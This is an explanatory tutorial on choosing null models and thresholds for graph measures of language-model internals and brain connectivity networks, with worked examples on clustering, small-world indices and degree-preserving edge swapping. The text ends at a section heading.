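# Choosing null models for graph-based claims about the internals of neural networks

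## Graphs of model internals and what a null model tests

Researchers often describe a trained neural network as a graph, which is a set of points called nodes with lines called edges joining some of the pairs. The nodes may stand for single neurons, larger components or states the network passes through. Researchers can then apply the measures of network science and report that the graph has tight clusters, short routes or a few heavily connected parts. Almost every graph has these features to some degree, so researchers need a null model for comparison. A null model is a method for generating random graphs that keep chosen properties of the observed graph and randomise the rest. Comparing the observed graph with these random graphs shows how much of a finding could be expected from the kept properties and chance alone.

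Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, built such a graph for several large language models. The nodes were attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They recorded each head's activity while the model answered abstract reasoning questions, scored every pair of heads by how similar their activity was, and kept the most similar quarter of the pairs as edges. They reported that the graphs are "small-world", meaning that heads form tight clusters but are only a few steps apart. On the easier questions, the small-world index was 1.82 for Qwen3-14B and 0.92 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

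The figure of 1.82 is relative to a set of random graphs. The index is built from ratios whose denominators come from these graphs, so generating them by a different method would give a different figure for the same model.

### Measuring a graph by hand

An example graph has six nodes, A to F, and seven edges. Three edges join A, B and C into a triangle, three join D, E and F into another, and the seventh joins C to D.

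A graph's *density* is the share of possible edges that are present. Six nodes make 15 pairs, and seven of them are linked here, so the density is 7/15, or 0.47. A node's *degree* is its number of edges, which is three for C and D and two for the others. Edges can also have a *direction*, when influence runs one way, and a *weight*, a number for how strong the link is. With directed edges, a node has an in-degree and an out-degree. A node's *strength* is the sum of its edges' weights. A *hub* is a node whose degree or strength is far higher than that of most others. The researcher decides how much higher it must be, but C and D would hardly qualify.

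The *clustering coefficient* measures how often two neighbours of a node are themselves neighbours.

| Node | Neighbours | Pairs of neighbours | Pairs with an edge | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | C, E, F | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| E | D, F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | D, E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the last column is 0.78. A second common definition pools all the pairs of neighbours first. Six of the ten pairs have an edge between them, which gives 0.60. Humphries and Gurney (2008) gave the small-world index its usual form in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, where they warned that the two definitions can differ tenfold on some networks.

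*Path length* is the smallest number of edges on a route between two nodes. From A to E it is three, by way of C and D, and the average over all 15 pairs is 1.8. If any pair has no route between them, their distance is infinite, and so is the average. *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks* avoids this problem with *global efficiency*, the average of one divided by the distance, which counts an unconnected pair as zero. The six-node graph has an efficiency of 0.69. Deleting the bridge lowers the efficiency to 0.40 and makes the average path length infinite.

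*Modularity* scores a proposed division of the nodes into groups. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) defines it as the weight observed inside the groups minus the weight expected there under a null model. If the two triangles are the groups, six of the seven edges fall inside them. Each triangle holds half of all the edge ends, so an edge with randomly chosen ends would fall inside the first triangle a quarter of the time and inside the second another quarter. The expected number of edges inside the groups is therefore 3.5, and the surplus is 2.5. Dividing the surplus by the total number of edges, as is customary, gives a modularity of 0.36. Modularity already includes a null model, but a separate test is still needed because an algorithm that searches for the best grouping will usually find one with a positive score in a random graph too.

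### What the nodes and edges stand for

These calculations depend only on the graph's *topology*, not on what A to F are. In this literature, topology means which nodes connect to which, and has little to do with the branch of mathematics that studies shapes. Graphs drawn from learned networks differ a great deal in what their connections represent.

In a *weight graph*, the nodes are usually neurons and the edges are the trained connection weights, directed from input to output. The designer fixes much of the wiring. In a plain layered network, where each layer feeds only the next, two neighbours of a neuron never connect to each other. The clustering coefficient is therefore exactly zero before and after training, but a comparison with random graphs that ignore the layers would make this design constraint look like a finding.

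A *similarity graph*, such as Huang and colleagues' graph of attention heads, joins units that behave alike. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built another kind in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. Its nodes are neurons, and each edge weight is the correlation between two neurons' activity as the model reads a text token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The edges are undirected, and an edge is not evidence that one unit affects the other. Every pair of neurons has some correlation, so the raw graph is complete. Zheng and colleagues count over 26 million entries in the correlation matrix for a layer of 5,120 neurons in Qwen2.5-14B. The graph becomes sparse only after someone picks a threshold.

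In an *attribution graph*, each directed edge estimates how much one node influenced another on a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the possible outputs, and the model's features (internal patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a place name). A *circuit* is a smaller subgraph that researchers propose as the mechanism for some task, and they can test the proposal by disabling parts of the circuit.

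Graphs of successive reasoning states record a process in time. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) split a model's written reasoning at the line breaks, averaged its internal activity over each step, and sorted the steps from all questions into 200 clusters. The clusters are the nodes. For each question, a directed edge runs from each step's cluster to the next step's, so the graph traces a walk through the clusters.

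The same measure therefore describes different things in different graphs. A triangle in Huang and colleagues' graph means that three heads respond alike. In a graph of reasoning states, a triangle can form only if the model returns to a state it has already visited. The random graphs used for comparison should reflect these differences, so no single null model suits all of these graphs.

### The test and its one rule

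*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, a critique of how brain researchers use null models, describes a test whose steps apply unchanged to artificial neural networks. The researcher chooses a measure and computes it on the observed graph. The researcher then generates many random graphs that match chosen features of the observed one and are otherwise as random as possible, and computes the measure on each. The result reported is how far the observed value lies from the random ones and how often a random graph gives a value at least as extreme.

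The simplest null model is the *Erdős–Rényi random graph*, which keeps only the number of nodes and edges. Seven edges can be placed among six labelled nodes in 6,435 ways, and the model picks one of these with equal probability. Many of the resulting graphs look nothing like the original, and some have a node with no edges.

A stricter null model also keeps every node's degree, usually by swapping the ends of pairs of edges. Only 54 of the 6,435 graphs meet that requirement. Their average clustering is 0.21, against 0.78 in the observed graph, a ratio of 3.7. This ratio does not measure how surprising the observed value is, because it leaves out how often random graphs reach that value. Six of the 54 graphs are also two triangles with a bridge, so one random graph in nine reaches it.

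A null model tests only the properties it randomises. In all 54 graphs, C and D have three edges each, so no comparison with these graphs can show that the degrees are unusual. The Erdős–Rényi graph does randomise the degrees, so it cannot separate the effect of the degrees from the effect of any finer property. If the observed graph scores higher than the Erdős–Rényi graph, uneven degrees may be the whole explanation.

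*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) tested artificial networks wired like a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. These networks had an advantage over random controls that matched only the connectome's global statistics, but the advantage disappeared when the random graphs also kept each node's incoming and outgoing degree. Across five such rewired graphs, with three training runs on each, the differences in loss (the training error) were close to zero. The advantage apparently came from the connectome's degrees rather than its detailed wiring.

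*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives an example in which a result is significant against one null model but not against another. The measure is the strength of a "controllable core", a group of brain regions that can be activated with little stimulation. In a toy brain network, the strength is 3.02. Random networks with the same degrees have a median of 2.72, and 95% of them fall between 2.62 and 2.88, so the core looks highly significant. Random networks with the same degrees and modules have a median of 3.00, and the core is no longer significant (p = 0.36), so it adds no new information once the modules are known. The paper also treats small-world structure in the cortex as redundant with well-connected modules, and it finds at least one such circular analysis in 56% of the network-neuroscience studies it evaluated.

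A rejected null model is also easy to overinterpret, since it shows only that the matched statistics are not enough to produce a property. Something well short of the exact wiring might be enough. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of an insect larva's nervous system, correctly says that a property the random graphs reproduce comes from the statistics they match, but it goes too far in saying that a property they miss "requires the exact placement of synapses". The study in effect allows for a less specific explanation by adding a null model that also fixes the number of edges between each pair of 18 cell classes, to test whether cell class accounts for one of its results.

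A null model that preserved every property of the observed graph would return that same graph each time, so nothing could differ from it. Overly strict null models can also limit how far a result generalises, according to the review *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024). The sensible choice of which properties to preserve depends on the claim. A test of whether a model's heads cluster more than their degrees would produce must keep the degrees fixed and let the clustering vary.

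### Two small-world indices

Write C for the clustering coefficient, L for the average path length and E for global efficiency, and add "rand" for the values in random graphs. Two formulas go by the name of small-world index:

- (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand), the version of Humphries and Gurney, which Minegishi and colleagues use;
- (C/C_rand) × (E/E_rand), which Huang and colleagues use.

Both formulas give higher values when clustering exceeds the random level and paths stay short. Humphries and Gurney call a network small-world when their index is above 1, and readers tend to apply that cut-off to the second formula too.

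The two language-model papers also differ in their baselines. Minegishi and colleagues use approximate formulas for the Erdős–Rényi case instead of generating random graphs. For a graph with N nodes and an average degree of K, they take C_rand to be K/(N − 1) and L_rand to be ln N/ln K. Huang and colleagues average over random graphs that keep every node's degree. For the six-node graph, the first method gives 1.96, and the second, averaged over all 54 graphs with the same degrees, gives 3.55.

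Most of that gap comes from the baseline. With the same 54 graphs, the path-length formula gives 3.34, fairly close to 3.55. *On alternative formulations of the small-world metric in complex networks* (Zanin, 2015) similarly found that, with matching baselines, the two formulas nearly agreed on the connected networks among the 48 real ones it tested. On the disconnected networks they differed more, and either could give the higher value. The path-length formula has to be adjusted for a disconnected network, for example by keeping only the largest connected piece, and the adjustment changes what it measures.

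The choice of clustering coefficient alone can determine whether a graph counts as a small world. Humphries and Gurney computed their small-world index for a freshwater food web of 92 species and got 1.7 with the pooled definition and 0.74 with the node average, so the food web is a small world only under the pooled definition.

The index depends on a graph's size and density even when the formula and baseline are fixed. Clustering cannot exceed 1, and in an Erdős–Rényi graph it roughly equals the density. The clustering ratio can therefore reach at most about 4 in a graph with a quarter of its possible edges, and about 100 in one with a hundredth. Humphries and Gurney found that the index grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes across 27 real networks. Their fitted curve gives about 1.9 for a network of 100 nodes and about 160 for one of 10,000. They attribute this pattern to the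 networks' similar average degrees, which made the larger networks much sparser.

These distortions can remain even when a study tests only which of two groups scores higher. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters of Structural Correlation Networks*, compared brain scans of leukaemia survivors and healthy controls using three kinds of null model. The choice of null model affected which group differences they found and, at higher densities, which group scored higher.

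## How the choice of threshold created false differences between brains

Before researchers generate random graphs for comparison, they have to decide which edges the observed graph contains. In brain imaging, this decision has produced apparent differences between patients and healthy people, and applying a null model afterwards does not reliably remove them.

Most of the evidence comes from resting-state functional MRI, in which a scanner records slow changes in blood oxygen while a person lies still. Researchers divide the brain into regions, average the signal within each one, and correlate every pair of regions over time. This gives a square matrix of correlations, called the *functional connectivity*. To turn the matrix into a graph, they usually pick a threshold and keep only the pairs above it as edges. Many then *binarise* the graph by replacing every remaining correlation with 1.

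A *fixed-value threshold* keeps every edge whose correlation exceeds a set number, such as 0.3. A *fixed-density threshold*, which many papers call proportional thresholding, keeps the same share of strongest edges in every graph, such as the top 15%. In a teaching example from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM), a fixed value of 0.20 keeps 53% of possible edges in a patient's graph and 75% in a healthy control's. Keeping 20% in both graphs requires thresholds of 0.31 for the patient and 0.42 for the control.

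Researchers apply the same rules to artificial networks. Huang and colleagues fix the density of their attention-head graphs at 25%, and attribution graphs are also pruned with cut-offs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 brain regions, which make 4,950 pairs. Group A has 600 real connections. Group B has lost 250 of these at random and kept the other 350. Every real connection is stronger than every noise correlation, all regions have similar degrees, and the pooled clustering coefficient of group A's real connections is 0.50.

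| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed value, just above the noise** | | |
| Edges | 600 | 350 |
| Density | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Clustering | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Clustering divided by density | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **Fixed density of 10%** | | |
| Edges | 495 | 495 |
| Noise edges | 0 | 145 |
| Clustering | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Clustering divided by density | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The fixed-value threshold finds the real connections in both groups, so the two graphs differ in density. The difference in density alone lowers group B's clustering, because a triangle disappears when any of its three edges does. It also lengthens group B's paths. By the approximate formula that Minegishi and colleagues use, a random graph with group A's average degree of 12 has an average path length of about 1.9, and one with group B's average degree of 7 has about 2.4. A researcher could easily mistake these differences for a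 change in organisation. For clustering, comparison with an Erdős–Rényi null model corrects this mistake. The clustering expected under that model is roughly the graph's density, and both groups have 4.1 times the expected value.

With the fixed-density threshold, each graph must have 495 edges. Group A has enough real connections to reach that number, but group B has only 350, so the other 145 edges (29%) are noise. Noise edges seldom close triangles, so group B's clustering falls to about 0.21. Group B then looks more random than group A, even after dividing each group's clustering by the random level, though no connections were rearranged. The null model does not help because the researcher generates the random graphs from an observed graph that already contains the noise. The same false difference could appear between two language models whose attention heads differ in average similarity.

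Real thresholds never separate signal from noise cleanly. If an illness weakens a correlation from 0.32 to 0.28, a fixed-value threshold of 0.3 removes that connection from the graph even though it still exists.

### Patients and controls at equal density

Researchers adopted fixed-density thresholds to make groups comparable. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, a study of early psychosis, used ten such thresholds on the reasoning that equal numbers of edges would stop overall differences in connectivity from creating differences between patients and controls. Van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017) tested that reasoning in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*.

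Researchers took scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 controls, divided the cortex into 68 regions and kept the 15% of region pairs with the strongest correlations. The patients' graphs had higher global efficiency (p = 0.028) and somewhat lower clustering (p = 0.052), a combination that is commonly interpreted as a more random network. But the patients' overall connectivity, the average of all their positive correlations, was 4.8% lower. Across all 92 people, overall connectivity correlated strongly with efficiency (r = −0.87) and clustering (r = 0.82).

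Van den Heuvel and colleagues then removed the four patients with the weakest overall connectivity and the four controls with the strongest. The differences in efficiency (p = 0.43) and clustering (p = 0.52) disappeared. Random subsets of the same size still typically showed the difference in efficiency, so the smaller sample was not the reason. The differences also disappeared when the researchers removed seven controls and no patients, which rules out the loss of the most severely ill patients as the explanation.

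The other datasets gave less consistent results. Brain scans of autistic people showed the same pattern as in schizophrenia, but matching the groups meant dropping 28 of 79 participants, which greatly reduced statistical power. In attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the direction reversed, and patients had 1% stronger connectivity (not significant) and higher clustering (p = 0.029). An EEG dataset of 12 autistic children and 19 controls showed no significant difference in either measure, although efficiency still fell as connectivity rose (r = −0.60).

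The pattern does not depend on illness. Among 466 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, the 100 with the weakest overall connectivity had higher efficiency and lower clustering than the 100 with the strongest (p < 0.001 for both). The pattern also appeared within individuals. When the researchers split each scan in two, the half with weaker connectivity tended to give the more random-looking graph.

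Overall connectivity strength and the topology of fixed-density graphs clearly vary together, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. The proposed explanation is that weak correlations are more often noise. If so, the weakest edges kept for people with low connectivity should rarely appear in other people's graphs. These edges were rarer, but the correlation was only 0.16. Lower overall connectivity also doesn't always change which edges are kept. If one person's four correlations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 and another's are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, keeping the top half selects the same two edges for both.

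An illness could also both weaken connectivity and reorganise the network, in which case matching the groups would hide a real effect. Van den Heuvel and colleagues therefore argue only that the published differences may come from overall connectivity, or at least that the usual analysis cannot fully separate the two.

### Simulated brains with known changes

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the changes and can check whether the analysis recovers them. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders* (Hallquist and Hillary, 2018) surveys 106 clinical studies of conditions from Alzheimer's disease to depression, then reports two such simulations.

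The survey found that 53 studies used only fixed-value thresholds, 36 used only fixed-density ones and seven used both. The studies divided the brain in at least 50 ways, into 10 to 67,632 regions. In 57% of them, the researchers described their treatment of negative correlations inadequately or not at all. Only 27% gave clear figures for average degree, which readers need to judge whether two groups' graphs differ in density. Hallquist and Hillary concluded that the methods varied too much for a formal meta-analysis.

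The first simulation started from one healthy woman's correlation matrix for 264 regions and added random variation to create 50 "patients" and 50 "controls". In the patients, it raised the correlations of three randomly chosen regions by 0.14 on average and lowered those of three others by 0.04. The decrease was so small that direct comparisons of the regions' strengths usually did not find it significant. The simulation repeated this procedure 100 times and tested whether each region's degree, or its strength in weighted graphs, differed between the groups. A t value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant.

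| Method | Strengthened regions | Weakened regions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed density | t = 12.4 | t = −6.5 |
| Fixed value | t = 6.4 | t = −1.8 |
| Fixed value, adjusted for density | t = 12.4 | t = −6.6 |
| Weighted graph, no threshold | t = 5.5 | not significant (p = 0.19) |

All four methods found the strengthened regions. The fixed-density threshold also turned the slight weakening into a highly significant finding, because fixing the density fixes the average degree too. At a density of 10%, each graph of 264 regions has an average degree of 26.3. If three regions gain edges in the patients, other regions must lose just as many, starting with the edges barely above the threshold. Slightly weakened regions have more of these edges. Hallquist and Hillary call this problem "whack-a-node". It also occurred in reverse, when they strongly weakened some regions and slightly strengthened others.

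The fixed-density threshold exaggerated a small but real decrease in connectivity. The simulation had lowered connectivity in the weakened regions, and three unaltered regions used for comparison showed no difference. A significant result is still a false positive if the decrease represents, as Hallquist and Hillary intended, the kind of chance variation that any sample contains. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and do not explore how large the changes must be for the problem to arise.

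With a fixed-density threshold, a study will also miss any difference in the number of connections, which may be what an illness changes.

The second simulation tested whether a measure of the whole graph would detect large changes in its parts. Hallquist and Hillary strengthened the default mode network, a group of regions that is most active at rest, in the patients, and two networks involved in attention and control in the controls. They then applied fixed-density thresholds from 7.5% to 25% and computed Humphries and Gurney's small-world index against random graphs with the same degrees. The index showed no significant group difference at any density (average t = 0.36), although the groups differed greatly in the number of edges inside the default mode network (t = 33). Of the 106 studies in the survey, 69% tested for differences in measures of the whole graph, and a negative result from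 such a test gives little information about the regions or modules.

### The effect of one false connection

Researchers map the brain's physical wiring by *tractography*, which uses the diffusion of water through the brain to trace likely nerve-fibre paths, called streamlines. These maps have a related problem, because some of the streamlines are false. In *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015) measured how much error the false streamlines cause.

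The researchers built a clean reference network from one man's scan, keeping eight major pathways and the short fibres between neighbouring regions. They added up to 20 false streamlines, with 100 random draws for each number of streamlines, and recomputed four standard measures: global efficiency, clustering, the small-world index and betweenness (how often the shortest paths pass through a node). One false streamline on an existing edge significantly changed all four. When each false streamline created a new edge, one changed three of the measures, while clustering changed only after six were added.

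"Significantly" here means that the average shift was clear across the random draws, not that it was large. Adding streamlines to existing edges typically caused changes of under 3%. Drakesmith and colleagues point out that significant differences between patients and controls can be just as small.

Deleting edges with few streamlines reduced the influence of false edges but also moved the measures away from their true values. As the threshold rose, efficiency increased and clustering decreased, while betweenness and the small-world index rose over some ranges and fell over others.

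In a larger test, Drakesmith and colleagues took the networks of 248 healthy people and removed some streamlines between the hemispheres in half of the networks. They then tested for a difference between the altered and unaltered networks at thresholds from 0 to 30 streamlines. Clustering differed significantly only at thresholds from 1 to 7, and the small-world index only from 7 to 15. A study would therefore have reported a change only in clustering if it used a threshold of 3, and only in the small-world index if it used 10.

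### Remedies and their limits

Many researchers now run a *threshold sweep*, repeating the analysis over a range of thresholds. This exposes results that depend on one arbitrary choice, but it does not help with a bias that all the thresholds share. In the schizophrenia data, the influence of overall connectivity was visible at almost every density from 1% to 35%. In Hallquist and Hillary's first simulation, the problem occurred throughout the 5% to 25% range.

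Some studies reduce the sweep to one number per person, the *area under the curve* of the measure plotted against the threshold. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that this made the bias worse, so that even smaller differences in overall connectivity produced significant results. Using the area under the curve can also hide real effects that appear at only a few thresholds. In Drakesmith and colleagues' tests, it missed the change in global efficiency at every level of simulated damage. Their alternative, which tests each threshold separately and corrects for the number of tests, detected the change.

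Another common remedy is to apply a fixed-value threshold and enter each person's density as a covariate, so that the comparison is between people of statistically equal density. For individual regions, this brings back the constraint of the fixed-density rule, which is why the two methods have nearly identical rows in the simulation table. Hallquist and Hillary recommend looking for regional differences without the covariate, then adding it only to check whether a finding survives.

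Results adjusted for density can be hard to interpret. Schiavi, Petracca and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory‐motor network topology in multiple sclerosis*, compared 42 patients with 24 controls and found differences in modularity, global efficiency and average strength. After adjustment for density, only modularity still passed their corrected significance level of 0.008. The p-value for efficiency rose from 0.003 to 0.024, which is weaker evidence of a difference but doesn't show that there was none. Schiavi and colleagues concluded that density was the main source of the original differences. But multiple sclerosis destroys nerve fibres, which can lower density, so the adjustment may also have removed part of the disease's effect.

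Van den Heuvel and colleagues adjusted for overall connectivity instead of density. The schizophrenia differences were no longer significant (p = 0.82 for efficiency and 0.97 for clustering), but the clustering difference in ADHD remained (p = 0.035). They warn that this adjustment can remove much of a true difference in organisation if nearly all patients have weaker connectivity than the controls.

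Weighted graphs need no threshold because they keep all the correlations and give weak ones less weight. In the first simulation, they worked well for measuring the strength of individual regions. They are less reliable for measures built on paths and triangles, which van den Heuvel and colleagues found were still influenced by overall connectivity, though less strongly. A single false streamline also still affected the tractography networks, which were weighted.

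The *minimum spanning tree* takes the opposite approach and keeps only the strongest edges needed to connect all the nodes. For 100 regions that is 99 edges, or 2% of the possible total. Keeping so few edges lets in little noise, and van den Heuvel and colleagues found that overall connectivity had much less influence. However, a tree contains no triangles, so it cannot support any claim about clustering.

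Other methods use all the thresholds at once. *Statistical inference in brain graphs using threshold‐free network‐based statistics* (Baggio, Abos and colleagues, 2018) describes one that scores each connection by adding up results over a long series of thresholds. The score is high when the groups differ strongly at that connection and at adjoining ones. The researcher no longer has to choose a single threshold, but must choose two exponents that set how much the size and the strength of an effect count. Baggio and colleagues tried 260 combinations. The method identifies the connections that differ between groups but does not measure how the graph is organised.

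*Persistent homology* lowers the threshold gradually and records when separate pieces of the graph join and when loops appear and fill in. Hallquist and Hillary mention it as a promising way to compare graphs that divide the same brain into different sets of regions. A matrix of pure noise would also produce pieces and loops, as would structure that comes from correlation itself. A loop that persists over a wide range of thresholds is therefore evidence of organisation only if it outlasts the loops in suitable null matrices.

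### Practice in 2026

Both rules are still in use, and researchers now often report more than one threshold. In *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility*, Patchitt, Karapanagiotidis and colleagues (2026) studied why some people are more easily influenced by false information about their heartbeat. They scanned 41 healthy adults, built graphs of nine brain regions and used fixed densities of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, with 15% as the main one. They cite Hallquist and Hillary to support this range, although Hallquist and Hillary advise against using fixed densities to compare individual regions between groups.

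Patchitt and colleagues' main results are 14 associations that were significant at a graph density of 15% after correction for multiple tests. Of these, three were also significant after correction at 20%, one at 25% and none at 10%. Some of this drop occurs because the results were selected at 15%, but the graphs are also extremely small. Nine regions make 36 pairs, so a density of 15% leaves about five edges. Connecting nine regions takes at least eight edges, so every participant's graph was in separate pieces at 15%. With so few edges, adding or removing one can greatly change a region's measures. Patchitt and colleagues published the full comparison across thresholds, so readers can see this instability.

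In *Connectome disruptions after hypoxic-ischaemic injury associate with consciousness disorder severity*, Hilger, Rosenthal and colleagues (2026) compared the structural connectomes of 18 people in a coma after cardiac arrest with those of four healthy controls. They used a fixed-value threshold for the main analysis because fixed density can preserve spurious connections in damaged brains, and then repeated the analysis at a fixed density of 8%.

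Most results were the same under both threshold rules, but some comparisons between patient groups changed. With the fixed-value threshold, the three patients who went on to regain consciousness differed from the seven who showed only arousal, such as opening their eyes, in average degree and in a measure of damage to hubs (p = 0.04 for both). At fixed density, neither the hub measure nor average strength, which replaced degree, differed significantly between these groups. The difference in hub damage between patients with and without arousal was significant only at fixed density. The threshold rule may not fully explain these changes, because the fixed-density analysis also used weighted measures instead of binary ones.

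Hilger and colleagues also used null models to choose the thresholds. They counted a graph as a small world if its clustering and efficiency fell between those of random graphs and regular lattices with the same degrees, and they picked thresholds at which the healthy controls' graphs met this criterion. The controls' small-world structure at those thresholds therefore results from the selection and is not independent evidence about healthy brains.

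## Degree-preserving rewiring: how to do it and how to check it

After deciding which edges a graph contains, a researcher has to choose which random graphs to compare it with. The Erdős–Rényi model preserves only the numbers of nodes and edges, which is usually too little. It gives all nodes fairly similar degrees, whereas many real networks have a few hubs and many nodes with only one or two edges.

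Using an Erdős–Rényi graph as the null model, instead of one that preserves degrees, can reverse a conclusion. *Specificity and stability in topology of protein networks* (Maslov and Sneppen, 2002) analysed 4,549 links between 3,278 yeast proteins that bind to each other. It picked out 15 hubs and counted 20 links among them. An Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size would have about 0.1 links among any 15 proteins, so the hubs seem to link to each other far more than expected by chance. But hubs have so many links that some will join two hubs by accident. In random graphs with the same degrees, the 15 hubs had 56 links among them on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The real hubs therefore have far fewer links to each other than expected from their degrees.

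*Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of keeping degrees fixed to work by Moreno and Jennings in 1938. They studied which dining partners 26 girls at a training school preferred, and compared the answers with seven random networks made by hand, in which every girl still chose three partners.

### The clustering that degrees produce

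Claims about small worlds rest largely on clustering, and uneven degrees raise clustering too. Write N for the number of nodes, ⟨k⟩ for the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of the squared degrees. In a large random graph with fixed degrees, the expected clustering coefficient is about

(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)² / (N⟨k⟩³).

We can derive this formula by considering a node and two of its neighbours. An edge tends to lead to a node of high degree, because such nodes have more edge ends. A neighbour has (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ edges on average besides the one followed to reach it. If the two neighbours have i and j other edges, the chance of an edge between them is about ij/(N⟨k⟩), where N⟨k⟩ is the total number of edge ends. Averaging over i and j gives the formula.

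Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 10. If the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, as they nearly do in an Erdős–Rényi graph, ⟨k²⟩ is 110 and the expected clustering is 100²/1,000,000, or 0.01, the same as the density. If 40 of the nodes instead have a degree of 60 and the others have degrees of about 8, the average is still 10, but ⟨k²⟩ rises to about 212 and the expected clustering to about 0.04. This is four times the clustering expected in the Erdős–Rényi graph, though the edges are random except for the degrees.

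The effect is large in some real networks. *Why social networks are different from other types of networks* reports clustering of 0.11 for the World Wide Web, compared with 0.048 expected from its degrees alone. An Erdős–Rényi graph as sparse as the Web would have almost no clustering. The paper also cites simulations in which the Internet was less clustered than random graphs with the same degrees.

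The formula is only approximate when hubs are large, and it can give impossible values. If ten of the 1,000 nodes have a degree of 500, it gives an expected clustering of 6.4, although clustering cannot exceed 1. This happens because the formula treats ij/(N⟨k⟩) as a probability, when it is an expected number of edges. For two nodes of degree 500 it is about 25, but most graphs allow only one edge per pair. *Clustering of random scale-free networks* (2012) limits the formula to networks without high-degree nodes, and *Limit theorems for assortativity and clustering in null models for scale-free networks* (2017) shows that clustering can grow without limit in random graphs that allow repeated edges. Even at degree 60, the expected number of edges between two hubs is 0.36, so the figure of 0.04 is rough. For a network with hubs, generating the random graphs and measuring their clustering is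 safer.

### Swapping edges

The standard method starts from the observed graph and repeatedly exchanges the ends of two edges. For an undirected graph, the steps are:

1. Pick two edges at random, say u–v and x–y.
2. Choose at random between the two possible exchanges, which are u–x with v–y, and u–y with v–x.
3. If the exchange would join a node to itself or duplicate an existing edge, leave the graph as it is, but count the attempt.
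4. Otherwise, replace the two old edges with the two new ones.
5. Repeat until the graph has lost its resemblance to the original, apart from the degrees, and save it as one random graph.

In the six-node graph of two triangles and a bridge, replacing edges A–B and D–E with A–D and B–E is allowed. Every node keeps its degree, but the swap breaks both triangles and forms one new triangle (A, C and D), so average clustering falls from 0.78 to 0.28. Edges A–B and C–D cannot be swapped, because one possible swap would duplicate A–C and the other would duplicate B–C.

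In a directed graph, rewiring replaces the edges A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B, the only exchange that preserves every node's in-degree and out-degree. Maslov and Sneppen used it even for protein-binding data, in which the links have no natural direction. The data came from another team's screen, which tested one protein of each pair as "bait" and the other as "prey". Baits had more partners on average, so Maslov and Sneppen kept bait and prey degrees separate.

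Directed swaps cannot always reach every graph with the right degrees. For example, if a graph's only edges form the cycle a→b→c→a, the reversed cycle has the same degrees, but every swap would join a node to itself, so swaps never reach it. Fosdick and colleagues describe an extra move that reverses such a triangle.

Edge swapping preserves only degrees. As Betzel points out, it gives brain networks too many long-distance connections, and it can turn a correlation network into one that no real data could produce. Some claims therefore need null models that also preserve weights, distances or cell classes.

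### Biased samples

Every graph with the right degrees should have the same chance of appearing in the sample. The most common programming error, according to Fosdick and colleagues, is to retry until a swap succeeds without counting the failed attempts. This favours graphs from which many swaps are possible. Counting a failed attempt as a step, with the graph unchanged, removes the bias.

*On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* (Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, 2003) tests several algorithms on a network small enough to list every possible graph. One node sends out ten edges, another receives ten, and ten nodes in the middle each send one and receive one. There are 91 such graphs. In one of them, the sender links to all ten middle nodes and all ten link to the receiver. That graph allows 90 swaps, while each of the others allows only 17. An algorithm that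 ignored failed attempts would therefore produce it 5.6% of the time, about five times the 1.1% expected from uniform sampling. When Milo and colleagues counted failed attempts and generated 100,000 graphs, all 91 were equally common within sampling error.

They also tested *stub matching*, which cuts every edge in half and joins the halves at random. Starting again after every self-loop or duplicate edge gives a fair sample, but almost every attempt fails when the network has large hubs. Redrawing only the pair that caused the problem is much faster but biased. In the 91-graph test, this method produced the graph with all ten middle links too rarely.

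The bias also appeared in one of their four real networks, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. They counted *feed-forward loops*, in which A links to B, B links to C, and A also links directly to C. The random graphs averaged 88.3 loops with swapping and 94.5 with stub matching. Stub matching therefore lowered the worm's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its count exceeds the random average, from 3.6 to 3.0. Another shortcut is to finish the matching and then delete the self-loops and duplicates. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, warn that the resulting changes to the graph are far from random, because most of the deleted edges involve hubs.

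If a null model allows self-loops or repeated edges, the analyst must also choose whether to count each pattern of edges once or to count every way of pairing the edge ends. For example, suppose four nodes have degrees 2, 2, 1 and 1, and both self-loops and repeated edges are allowed. There are six patterns, of which two are connected, and 15 pairings, of which eight are connected. The probability that a random graph is connected is therefore 33% if patterns are counted and 53% if pairings are counted. Fosdick and colleagues recommend basing the choice on what the edges mean. If two people have phoned each other twice, joining one person's end of the first call to the other's end of the second describes nothing that could happen, so each pattern should count once. If neither self-loops nor repeated edges are allowed, both ways of counting give the same probabilities.

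### How many swaps are enough

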